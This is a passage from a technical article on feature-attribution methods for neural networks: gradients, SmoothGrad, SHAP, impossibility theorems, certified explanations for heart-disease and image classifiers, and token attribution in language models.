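The best scores add up to two thirds, so they violate completeness, which requires a total of 1. Completeness guarantees a correct forecast only for the change that moves the input all the way to the baseline. Yeh and colleagues show that if the test includes only that change, scores have the lowest possible infidelity exactly when they satisfy completeness. Scores of 1 and 0 would then have the same infidelity as two scores of one half.

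### Matching the change to the question

Yeh and colleagues give a formula for the best scores that holds for most distributions of changes. It averages the integrated gradients along each change, giving more weight to larger changes. With a particular distribution over sets of features, the formula leads to the Shapley value.

They also designed scores for the removal of random square patches from an image, since neighbouring pixels can often make up for a single missing one. On handwritten digits, these scores had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.88 for integrated gradients and 2.38 for gradient times input. The scores were certain to do best because they were designed to minimise infidelity. On ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation had a lower infidelity (0.15) than gradient times input (0.25), which is more surprising because guided backpropagation maps hardly change when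 the network's weights are scrambled. A map can apparently do better on this measure while depending less on what the network has learned.

An experiment with people gives better evidence that the choice of input change matters. Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one network to rely on the photograph and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen participants then saw explanations and tried to work out which half each network used.

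| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Best scores for removing one half | 0.00 | 88% |

Guessing would give 50%. Removing one half of the picture gave the best scores a large advantage, because it tests exactly what the participants needed to know. In practice, someone looking for an unknown flaw in a network rarely knows which regions to compare.

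### Averaging gradients over noise

SmoothGrad, the second method in that experiment, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = average of ∇f(x + ξ)

Here ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. People often use SmoothGrad to make speckled maps easier to read, but it also widens the perturbation space. In the one-input example at x = 2, the slope is 1 for noisy copies of the input that fall below 1 and 0 for the rest, so the SmoothGrad score is the probability that the noise is below −1.

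| σ | SmoothGrad score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.31 |

Noise that is narrow compared with the flat region leaves the score at zero. Wider noise reveals the slope beyond it.

Although SmoothGrad uses only infinitesimal slopes, it gives the best linear forecast for finite changes of a particular kind. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a short proof. Fit a straight line to the outputs at the noisy copies by minimising the average squared error. For one input, the best slope is

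(average of ξ × f(x + ξ)) / σ²

SmoothGrad is the average of f′(x + ξ) over Gaussian noise ξ. Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian noise, shows that this average minimises infidelity when the changes to the input are Gaussian noise of the same width. SmoothGrad is therefore good at predicting how the model responds to random noise in all the features at once, but this may tell a user little about the effect of deleting one of them.

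In Yeh and colleagues' tests, smoothing lowered infidelity or left it unchanged for every method and dataset. For plain gradients on handwritten digits, infidelity fell from 4.12 to 1.84 when the change replaced the image with a noisy baseline. Yeh and colleagues prove that some smoothing helps under certain conditions, though too much smoothing would presumably hide real differences between inputs.

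### SHAP and the table of neighbourhoods

Han and colleagues describe eight methods as ways of fitting a linear model to a complicated one. The methods differ in how they measure error and in their neighbourhood, the changed inputs used to fit the linear model. One of them estimates SHAP values, which are widely used and based on the Shapley value.

SHAP starts with a function v(J). This is the model's average output when the features in the set J keep their actual values and the others take values from randomly chosen data points. If there are d features, the score of feature j is

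SHAPⱼ = Σ over sets J without j of [|J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d!] × [v(J with j added) − v(J)]

The second bracket is the effect of adding feature j to J. The first is a weight that makes the sum an average over every order of adding the features. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the data, so SHAP is complete.

In the two-input network at (1, 1), suppose half the background points are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The average output is 0.5. Fixing either input at 1 raises the average to 1, and fixing the other then has no effect. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.25. If all the background points were (0, 0), each would score 0.5. The scores therefore depend on the background data as well as on the model and the input.

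Computing SHAP scores exactly requires calculating v for every set of features, and 30 features have more than a billion sets. KernelSHAP estimates the scores by fitting a weighted linear model to a sample of sets. Han and colleagues include KernelSHAP in the following table, along with C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise instead of deleting features.

| Method | Changes in the neighbourhood | What the linear model has to match |
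|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Add Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Add Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| Gradient | Add Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Scale the whole input by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Scale the whole input by a factor approaching 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Set random groups of features to zero, with more weight on changed inputs close to the original | Outputs |
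| KernelSHAP | Set random groups of features to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Set one feature to zero | Drop in output |

The gradient is SmoothGrad with zero noise, and gradient times input is integrated gradients with the gradient taken only at the end of the path. Some methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, do not fit in the table.

For continuous inputs, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover a linear model's weights. Gradients and SmoothGrad do this, while integrated gradients and removal methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Recovering the weights is a weak reason to prefer gradients for explaining an output, because a feature's contribution also depends on its value.

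Oscillating functions provide a stronger argument against relying on removal. Take f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1, where the output is 0. Removing the feature by setting x to 0 leaves the output at 0, so occlusion gives the feature a score of 0. But halving x raises the output to 1. The gradient at x = 1 is −π, so here it detects a feature that removal misses.

### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

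Han and colleagues prove a theorem they call "no free lunch" about explanations that approximate a model with a member of a simpler family, such as straight lines. If D is the smallest worst-case error that any member of the family can achieve over all possible inputs, then however well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least D.

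The proof constructs the second neighbourhood from the input, among all possible inputs, where the explanation's error is largest. That error must be at least D, because no member of the family has a smaller worst-case error than D. The new neighbourhood consists of the points on the straight line from the original input to this one.

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) between 0 and 2, the best straight line is 0.25 + 0.5x. It is off by 0.25 at each end and in the middle, so D is 0.25. The gradient at x = 2 gives the horizontal line y = 1, which matches f from 1 to 2 but is off by 1 at x = 0.

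The theorem concerns the largest error in the second neighbourhood, which may be much larger than the average error. That neighbourhood may also include inputs that never occur in practice. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an explanation that works for every change a particular user cares about. If the model is a straight line, D is zero and the theorem places no limit on the explanation.

Han and colleagues illustrated this with two datasets. One had 20 health, economic and population measures for predicting life expectancy in different countries, and the other had 24 measures for predicting whether people with home-equity credit would fall badly behind on payments. For 100 test examples, they took the features that each method ranked lowest and either set them to zero or added Gaussian noise to them. If the ranking is good, these changes should barely affect the prediction.

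LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when features were set to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added. The same pattern appeared when the top-ranked features were changed instead, and it held across both datasets and several models. Which kind of method does best can therefore depend on how the evaluator changes the features.

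In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for the deletion test, which removes pixels in ranked order. Even for a linear model, replacing features with zero favours gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, while adding uniform noise favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad. For example, if the model computes 3a + b at a = 1 and b = 10, setting b to zero changes the output by 10, while setting a to zero changes it by only 3. But adding 0.5 to b changes the output by 0.5, while adding 0.5 to a changes it by 1.5.

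Picard and colleagues then compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion test's ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. The insertion test, which starts from a blank or noisy image and restores pixels, gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images very unlike those the network normally handles. Among the replacements tested, those that removed more information tended to make the images more unnatural. With most of the replacements, the network still predicted a class confidently when nothing of the photograph was left.

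### When attribution is no better than guessing

Forecasts of how a model responds to small changes can fail completely when an attribution method also takes distant inputs into account. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, January 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for each model. The model itself need not be linear.

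Suppose someone uses a feature's score to predict whether raising the feature by up to 0.1 will raise or lower the model's output. If the model is flexible enough to bend between the input and the baseline, as neural networks easily are, the theorem shows that in the worst case this works no better than tossing a coin. The probability of being right when the output rises and the probability of being right when it falls add up to at most 1, and a coin toss also gives 1, with 0.5 for each.

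The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function elsewhere so that the method produces any chosen score. Two piecewise linear functions of a single input, with a baseline of 0, show how this works.

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Output at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Score at 1 from integrated gradients or SHAP | 1 | 1 |
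| Gradient at 1 | 1 | −1 |

With one feature, completeness forces the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The two functions therefore get the same score, although raising the input from 1 to 1.1 has opposite effects on their outputs. Changing the output at 0 can give the score any other value without affecting the function near 1. With several features, one can add together one such function per feature, and SHAP and integrated gradients then score each feature using only its own function.

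The score of 1 correctly measures the effect of removing the feature, which lowers both outputs by 1. It does not predict the effect of a much smaller change near 1, because it covers the whole route from 0 to 1, and the function's behaviour along the rest of the route can hide what happens near 1. A wider perturbation space is therefore not automatically better. Methods that average over large changes can capture effects that gradients miss in saturated models, but they can also miss the effects of small changes.

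Bilodeau and colleagues also show that gradients are perfectly reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes. If the slope is positive, a small enough increase in the feature must raise the output. But how small depends on the function and can't be determined from the gradient. For example, a function could rise for the first 0.001 beyond the input and then fall, so that an increase of 0.1 lowers the output even though the gradient at the input is positive.

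### Tests on trained networks

An impossibility theorem only shows that bad cases exist, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with trained networks. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing.

SHAP scores can mislead about direction even when the function is simple. Take f(x) = 2x, and suppose x averages 5 in the data. At x = 3, the SHAP score is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, although raising x would raise the output. At x = 7 the score is +4, and raising x has the same effect. The sign of the score shows whether the feature's contribution is above or below average. If half the examples lie on each side of the average, someone who uses the sign to choose a direction will be right half the time. This matters for "recourse", one of the tasks in the paper, where a person who received an unfavourable decision wants to know what to change.

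Forecasts for very small changes can also be hard to check by running the model, because floating-point numbers have limited precision and a small enough change may not alter the computed output. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0000001 apart. If the output is just above 1, the slope is 0.0001 and the feature moves by 0.0001, the output should move by 0.00000001, which is too little to register. Backpropagation can still compute the slope, because it multiplies derivatives instead of subtracting two nearly equal outputs, so a gradient can be accurate about changes whose effect is too small to observe.

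### What a gradient reveals about an unknown function

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that gradients are completely uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. This seems to contradict the perfect answers from gradients. The paper represents the user's knowledge of the model as a set of possible functions. Learning the model's prediction at one input rules out some of these functions, and an explanation may rule out more. The paper calls the explanation informative if it narrows the possible predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

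The proof uses the fact that a tiny wiggle can have any slope. Given any function that fits the known prediction and any finite sample of other inputs, we can change the function only in a very small region around the original input, so that it has the required gradient there and the same predictions on the sample. The gradient therefore rules out none of the possible predictions on the sample. This works even if the user knows that the function is within a tiny distance of a straight line, or that its slopes never exceed some limit.

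The two results are compatible. Bilodeau and colleagues choose the size of the change after fixing the function, so they can always make it small enough for the gradient to predict the response. Günther and colleagues consider a user who has the gradient but doesn't know for what size of change it is accurate. Users of saliency maps are usually in this situation.

Gradients become informative if the user also knows a limit on how fast the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of input, a change of size d moves the output by the slope times d, with an error of at most βd²/2. For the saturating function 1 − exp(−5x), the slope at x = 1 is 0.034 and β is 25 for inputs from 0 upwards. The gradient is therefore guaranteed to predict the direction of the output's change correctly for input changes smaller than about 0.0027. Removing the feature is a change of 1, for which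 the error bound is 12.5. Because the output always stays between 0 and 1, this bound is correct but useless for predicting the effect of removal.

Corners in ReLU networks make this harder because the slope jumps there, so no finite β exists. Günther and colleagues show that knowing the gradient is stable in some region around the input is enough, but learning this requires information from beyond the input.

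They find a similar limit for SHAP applied to decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests. SHAP is uninformative if the trees can be arbitrarily deep and informative if their depth has a known limit. The SHAP scores at an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with it. A deep enough tree can leave all of these unchanged and still produce any predictions on a finite sample. A tree with at most K successive tests has no more than 2^K different outputs, which limits how freely its predictions can vary. The negative results hold for explanations at any finite number of inputs, so collecting more explanations does not solve the problem.

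"Uninformative" is a strong word for some of these cases. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, SHAP gives exactly each feature's contribution minus its average contribution. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this, but still count SHAP as uninformative when those functions can be arbitrarily complicated, because the scores don't constrain the model's predictions at other inputs. That may not matter to a user who only wants to divide one prediction among its features. Günther and colleagues also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data. Their results cover only tabular data.

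### Attempts to escape the theorem

Some follow-up work changes the assumptions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity. It chooses attributions for indicator functions, which are 1 inside some region and 0 outside, then adds them up to explain more complicated models. The impossibility theorem does not apply to methods without completeness, but dropping completeness does not by itself make a method's forecasts accurate. Occlusion, for example, is linear and often incomplete, and it still gives the two functions in the table above the same score.

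*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest. Their theorem needs functions with many pieces, but *Sum-of-Parts* finds that one score per feature can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the two-input network, giving the group of both inputs a score of 1 and each input alone a score of 0 would correctly predict the effects of all three removals. Many features can form an enormous number of groups, so *Sum-of-Parts* trains a network to choose which ones to score.

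### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state exactly what they want to know and then evaluate the model repeatedly on suitably changed inputs. This is good advice when the question involves few features. For the one-input function at x = 2, evaluating it at 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 gives outputs of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Those four outputs show both the flat region and the drop beyond it, which no single score can do. The user also doesn't need to assume that the model is smooth or convert a score into a prediction.

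The number of model evaluations needed rises quickly when features interact. Suppose a credit model has 24 features and the user wants to try 20 values of each. Changing one feature at a time takes 480 evaluations, and covering every pair of features takes 110,400. Removing every possible group of features takes nearly 17 million. Random sampling takes fewer, but estimating how often a change would reverse a decision, to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, can still take about 9,600. That may require little compute for a small model but a lot for a large one, especially if the user has to repeat it for each prediction. A gradient covers all the features in a single backward pass, so it can still help the user decide which changes to try first, but a low score doesn't prove that a feature is unimportant.

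A user who queries the model directly still has to choose a perturbation space: how far each feature should move, which features should move together and what should replace a removed feature. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that different reasonable choices can reverse which of two explanations is judged more faithful. The paper compares infidelity with two other measures, including "comprehensiveness", the drop in output after removing the top-ranked features.

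Such a reversal can happen with f = 3a + b at a = 1, b = 1. Suppose one explanation gives a and b scores of 300 and 100, and another gives them scores of 1 and 2. If the test removes one feature at a time, the second explanation has far lower infidelity, at 2.5 against about 49,000, because its scores are much closer to the actual drops of 3 and 1. But the first explanation scores higher on comprehensiveness because it correctly ranks a above b, and removing its top feature lowers the output by 3, compared with 1 for the second. Infidelity is the better measure for predicting how much the output will change, and comprehensiveness is better when the only goal is to find the most influential feature.

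Shanklin and colleagues think the intended use has to justify the choice. Their main example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse a loan, listing the principal reasons. They examine an American bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons with Shapley-type scores. The legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. An applicant might want to know how they differ from the average applicant, or what change would have got the loan approved, and these questions can have different answers.

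Testing a model on random changes can miss rare behaviour. If 1% of the permitted changes would reverse a decision, it takes 299 random changes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. Even if none of the 299 reverses the decision, another permitted change may.

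## Certified explanations for heart-disease predictions

A certified explanation is a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees that no change to the other features within a stated distance ε can alter the predicted class. The guarantee covers every such change, while random tests check only a sample of them. The explanation identifies which features are in the set but does not score them.

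Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define these "distance-restricted" explanations. Let x be the input and S a set of its features. S is sufficient at distance ε if

class(z) = class(x) for every input z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε and zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S

The distance ‖z − x‖ is usually the largest change to any single feature, so all the features outside S can change by up to ε at the same time. The full set of features is always sufficient, because fixing every feature leaves only x itself, so the aim is to find a small sufficient set. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature breaks the guarantee, and smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer features.

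### Freeing features one at a time

The usual way to find a minimal set uses a robustness checker, a program that either proves that every input in a region gets the same class or finds one that doesn't (an adversarial example).

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can move by up to ε along with any features freed earlier.
3. Run the checker. If it proves that the class cannot change, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again permanently.
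4. Repeat for each remaining feature.

With 13 features, this takes 13 runs. The final set is minimal because each feature in it failed a check. Freeing more features afterwards only permits more changes, so the change that caused the failure is still possible at the end.

A minimal set is not always the smallest. Suppose three features lie between 0 and 1, and the class is positive if x₁ is at least 0.5 or if x₂ and x₃ are both at least 0.5. At (1, 1, 1) with ε = 1, freeing x₁ first leads to the explanation {x₂, x₃}, while freeing x₂ and x₃ first leads to the smaller explanation {x₁}.

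When the checker runs out of time, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the feature fixed, which preserves the guarantee but may leave unnecessary features in the set.

### When no feature appears to matter

If no change within ε alters the class, every z within ε has the same class as x. The definition then holds even when S is empty and z doesn't have to match x on any feature, so the empty set is sufficient. It is also the only minimal explanation, because any other set remains sufficient after losing a feature.

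For example, a classifier with two features between 0 and 1 might predict the positive class when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. For the input (1, 1), the worst permitted change lowers every free feature by ε.

| ε | Lowest sum, both free | Lowest sum, one fixed | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | Empty |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Empty |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | One feature |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | One feature |

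With both features free, the lowest sum is 2 − 2ε, which stays at or above 1 until ε exceeds 0.5. Beyond that, fixing either feature is enough, since the sum is then at least 2 − ε. The input and classifier are the same in every row.

Even at ε = 1, the explanation contains only one of the two features, and the order of the checks determines which. A feature that is left out may therefore still be relevant, because the explanation may contain another feature in its place. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a procedure for listing all the minimal explanations, which would show, for instance, whether a sensitive feature appears in any of them.

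Another example has no redundancy. The classifier has a single feature and predicts class 1 when its value is at least about 0.695. At an input of 0, the explanation is empty for ε = 0.5 and contains the feature for ε = 0.7. At an input of 0.7, ε = 0.006 is enough to include it. With ε = 0.1, the only feature would therefore seem to matter at 0.7 but not at 0.

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) treats an empty result as having no valid explanation and recommends a larger ε. Under the definition, though, the empty set is a correct but narrow answer. It establishes that small changes cannot alter the predicted class, but not which features produced it.

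### The heart-disease measurement

Finding the smallest set is much harder than finding a minimal one. For neural networks in general, it can take exponentially many runs of the checker. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues reduce the work in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) by using neural additive models, which add up the outputs of many small networks. Their model for the Heart Disease data has one small network for each of the 13 features and one for each pair of features. The sign of the total, F(x), determines the class. The model was right for 52 of the 61 test patients.

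For each small network, the method bounds how far the output could move towards the other class if some of the inputs were free to vary. If these bounds add up to no more than the size of F(x), the class cannot change. An optimisation program then looks for the smallest set of fixed features that passes this test.

The test is stricter than the definition because it lets a feature that enters several small networks take a different value in each. Suppose a free feature enters two networks. They output −2 and 3 when the feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1, so the real total is 1 either way. The test adds the two worst cases, gets −4, and unnecessarily requires the feature to stay fixed. Sets that pass the test are always sufficient, but they may be larger than necessary.

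Refaeli and colleagues ran the method with two ranges of permitted changes. The narrower range used ε = 0.1, which means a tenth of a standard deviation because they had standardised the five continuous features. The wider range let each continuous feature take any value between its lowest and highest in the training data. The table gives sizes as percentages of the 13 features. The two greedy methods free one feature at a time, either in a fixed order or starting with the features to which the model is least sensitive.

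| Method | Size at ε = 0.1 | Patients solved | Mean time | Size over full range | Patients solved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest set under the strict test | 29.1% | 61 of 61 | 131 s | 61.2% | 60 of 61 | 303 s |
| Greedy, fixed order | 27.1% | 48 of 61 | 2,766 s | 53.5% | 51 of 61 | 2,821 s |
| Greedy, least sensitive first | 34.2% | 11 of 61 | 3,369 s | 53.5% | 13 of 61 | 3,196 s |

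The average explanation grew from about 3.8 features to 8.0, although the model and its predictions stayed the same. It could not have shrunk, because any set of features that is sufficient for a wide range of changes is also sufficient for a narrower one, so the finding is how much it grew. Someone who saw only the results for ε = 0.1 would conclude that about nine of the 13 features could be ignored, but over the full range only five could be, on average.

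The new method's clearest advantage is speed. In both settings, the fixed-order greedy method found smaller sets on average than the new method, which is possible because it uses the ordinary definition instead of the strict test. But the greedy methods did not finish for every patient, so the averages are hard to compare. An exhaustive search for the smallest sets finished for only 14 patients at ε = 0.1, and those sets averaged 2.1 features. These were probably the easiest cases, because the search tries small sets first.

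For one patient, the model predicted no heart disease, and the explanation at ε = 0.1 consisted of five categorical features: chest-pain type, resting ECG result, exercise-induced angina, the slope of the ST segment (part of the ECG trace) and thalassemia status. A smallest set would not include features that cannot change, so the categorical features must have been free to switch category even at this distance. The continuous features, including age, blood pressure and cholesterol, could move by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and none of them had to be fixed. This suggests that the growth from 29.1% to 61.2% came mainly from letting the continuous features move further.

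For the same patient, the sensitivity-guided greedy method found a different sufficient set of eight features, which included sex and maximum heart rate but not thalassemia status. Refaeli and colleagues' result shows only that no set of four or fewer features passes their stricter test, although they take it to certify that no explanation that small exists.

Empty explanations are common when all features are continuous. On a diabetes dataset with eight continuous features, the exhaustive search finished for all 154 test patients at ε = 0.1. The smallest explanations averaged 0.62 features, so at least 58 patients must have had an empty one.

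### Certified explanations for images

Wu and colleagues' system, VeriX, applies the one-at-a-time method to the pixels of an image. To choose the order, it changes each pixel on its own and measures the effect on the class score, much as occlusion does. It then frees the pixels with the smallest effect first. For handwritten digits, the explanations averaged 181 of the 784 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. Each failed check also produces an altered image with a different class, so the user gets a counterexample for every pixel in the explanation.

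The explanations often include black background pixels. A network may recognise a 2 partly because certain pixels are black, which rules out a 0 or a 3. Gradient times input would score those pixels zero because their value is zero.

Wu and colleagues used an ε of 5% of the brightness range for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. They acknowledge that choosing ε is difficult, because the method can mark very few pixels as irrelevant if ε is too large and marks nearly all of them if it is too small. For one handwritten 0, every pixel was irrelevant at 1%. They suggest colouring each pixel by the largest ε at which it is still irrelevant, from 100% down to 5%, and letting the user choose.

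They also compare VeriX with Anchors, which selects image segments meant to be almost sufficient for the prediction. When they replaced the rest of the image with parts of other images, up to 1,000 times per explanation, only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations for digits held every time. They list VeriX as 100% robust, but its guarantee covers only changes of up to 5%, so the two figures measure different things.

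Checking pixels one by one is slow. VeriX took almost three minutes per digit and 14 minutes per traffic sign. But pixels that pass separate checks can't safely all be freed together. As *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out, two pixels can each be irrelevant alone and still change the class together. In the two-feature example above, at ε = 0.6, either feature can be free but not both.

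FAME frees many pixels at once by bounding their combined effect. For each rival class, it calculates an upper bound on that class's lead over the predicted class:

bound at the original image + sum of the freed pixels' largest possible contributions

If this is zero or less for every rival, freeing the whole group is safe. The method starts with pixels whose possible contributions are small. It then recalculates the bounds with a limit on how many more pixels may change, which tightens them and often lets it free more pixels. Because the bounds are approximate, some unnecessary pixels can remain. Boumazouza and colleagues remove these with VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX.

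| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

The combination gave smaller explanations for three of the four networks. Boumazouza and colleagues set ε at 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs to match earlier experiments with VeriX+. That makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that these distances are useful to someone trying to understand a prediction. They also averaged only over images whose class could change within ε, so the sizes in the table exclude images with empty explanations.

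### Choosing the distance

One reason to keep ε small is to make the computation feasible. According to Huang and Marques-Silva, earlier methods for certified explanations set no limit on the distance and could handle networks with only about 20 ReLU units. With ε at 0.05 or 0.1, Huang and Marques-Silva explained aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units. The larger ε took longer because the checker had more inputs to rule out. This argument is weaker for the heart-disease model, where the full range took only a little over twice as long and the method still solved all but one case.

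Small distances can also keep the inputs realistic. Wu and colleagues consider it unnecessary and unrealistic to allow every possible input. The full range in the heart-disease test lets age, cholesterol and maximum heart rate vary independently, so it includes combinations that no real patient would have. Some of the eight features in an average explanation may be needed only to rule out such patients, in which case 61.2% is too high for practical purposes. But small changes can be unrealistic too. Letting each pixel change by 5% permits the faint patterns that fool image classifiers, and an explanation may include a pixel only because of those patterns.

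The strongest argument for certified explanations is that, unlike gradients, they come with a guarantee covering every combination of input changes within a stated distance, ε. This guarantee is valuable if ε matches a real source of variation. For example, if a clinic knew that its blood-pressure readings were accurate to within a tenth of a standard deviation, a certificate for that distance would show whether measurement error could change the prediction.

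The guarantee does not cover larger changes, which is a serious limitation when the goal is to find out what a prediction depends on. In the additive model, the worst-case effects of the free features must add up to no more than the size of F(x). If the possible effects stay the same, more features can be left free when the prediction is more decisive. The features behind a clear-cut prediction are therefore the most likely to be missing from its explanation, much as gradients can miss important features when the output is saturated. The certificate covers only the class, so a probability could fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without any feature being included in the explanation.

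Izza and Marques-Silva show that any classifier with continuous features and more than one class has inputs on the boundary between classes, where the explanation is non-empty however small ε is. A single ε can therefore produce empty explanations for inputs far from the boundary and long ones for inputs close to it, even if the model uses the same features for both. Reporting the smallest feature sets at several values of ε, along with the value at which the explanation first becomes non-empty, would make this visible.

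## Which words in a prompt mattered to a language model

A word can't change slightly the way a blood-pressure reading can. Language models read text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary and look up an embedding for each token, a list of often several thousand numbers. The network accepts any numbers there, so backpropagation can compute a derivative for each one. A common saliency score for a token is the norm of the vector of its derivatives. Gradient times input instead multiplies each number in the embedding by its derivative and adds up the products.

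These derivatives measure the model's response to tiny changes in a word's embedding, but the changed embeddings correspond to no word. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "Tuesday" at (1, 0) and its nearest neighbour, "Wednesday", at (0.8, 0.6). The gradient at "Tuesday" gives the response to a move to (1.001, 0), but no prompt can produce that input. The smallest possible change to a token is a swap with its nearest neighbour, as Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*. In this example, the swap moves the embedding by about 0.63.

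Deleting the token or replacing it with a placeholder for absence is also a large change. A gradient predicts the effect of such a change well only if the network is nearly linear over the whole distance between the two inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary training does not encourage a network to be locally linear, and that a user may have no way to find out whether it is.

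### A fact stated twice

Consider the prompt "The meeting is on Tuesday. Don't forget, Tuesday. The meeting is on". A simple model of the next word might be

probability of "Tuesday" = σ(5m₁ + 5m₂ − 2)

where m₁ and m₂ are 1 if the first and second mentions are present and 0 if they are not. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a raw score into a probability.

| Prompt | Raw score | Probability of "Tuesday" |
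|---|---|---|
| Both mentions | 8 | 0.9997 |
| One mention | 3 | 0.953 |
| Neither mention | −2 | 0.119 |

With both mentions of the day present, the derivative of the probability with respect to either one is 0.0017. Removing one mention lowers the probability by 0.047, and removing both lowers it by 0.88. Someone who looked only at the gradient or at single removals could conclude that the model hardly used the day.

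Using raw scores solves the problem in this example because each mention adds 5. But the two mentions can also be redundant in their effect on raw scores. Language models copy information from earlier tokens through attention, which gives those tokens weights that add up to one. If the model splits its attention between the two mentions, removing one may shift its weight to the other, and the model copies the same word as before.

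### HETA

Pramanik and colleagues published Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA) in April 2026 to detect effects that a zero gradient can hide. HETA partly relies on second derivatives, but these can also be close to zero in the flat regions where the gradient is zero.

HETA scores each earlier token i for its effect on one target token:

score = Mᵢ × (β × Sᵢ + γ × Iᵢ)

- Mᵢ, the gate, estimates how much information flows from token i to the target position through attention. It combines the attention weights across layers with the size of the vectors they carry. The gates of all tokens add up to one.
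- Sᵢ measures curvature, using second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding.
- Iᵢ measures how much the predicted distribution over next tokens changes when the token is masked. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Pramanik and colleagues set β and γ to 0.5. They multiply the Hessian by random vectors, which needs only a few extra passes through the network. This avoids building the full matrix, which would have about 4.4 trillion entries for 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each.

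Only the masking term changes the input by a large amount, and it masks one token at a time, so in the meeting example it would be small for both mentions. Second derivatives could in principle show that the mentions substitute for each other, because the effect of one depends on the other. But HETA's algorithm uses only the part of the Hessian within each token's own embedding, which leaves out interactions between tokens. The score also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word supports the prediction or counts against it.

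Pramanik and colleagues removed each part in turn and found that the curvature term mattered least. The table shows averages over four language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The first test inserted internal values from a passage containing the evidence into a similar passage without it, then checked whether any of the five top-ranked tokens belonged to the evidence. The second replaced the answer in the passage with a plausible alternative and deleted tokens in ranked order. Higher scores are better in both tests.

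| Method | Evidence in top five | Deletion after replacing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| HETA without curvature | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| HETA without masking | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HETA without the gate | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Curvature helped HETA, and squared gradients don't seem to fully replace it. In a separate test, using them instead lowered a deletion score from 0.61 to 0.52 but nearly halved the running time. Even without second derivatives, however, HETA beat integrated gradients by a wide margin, so its advantage is weak evidence that gradients fell short because they lacked curvature.

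### A test set of mixed passages

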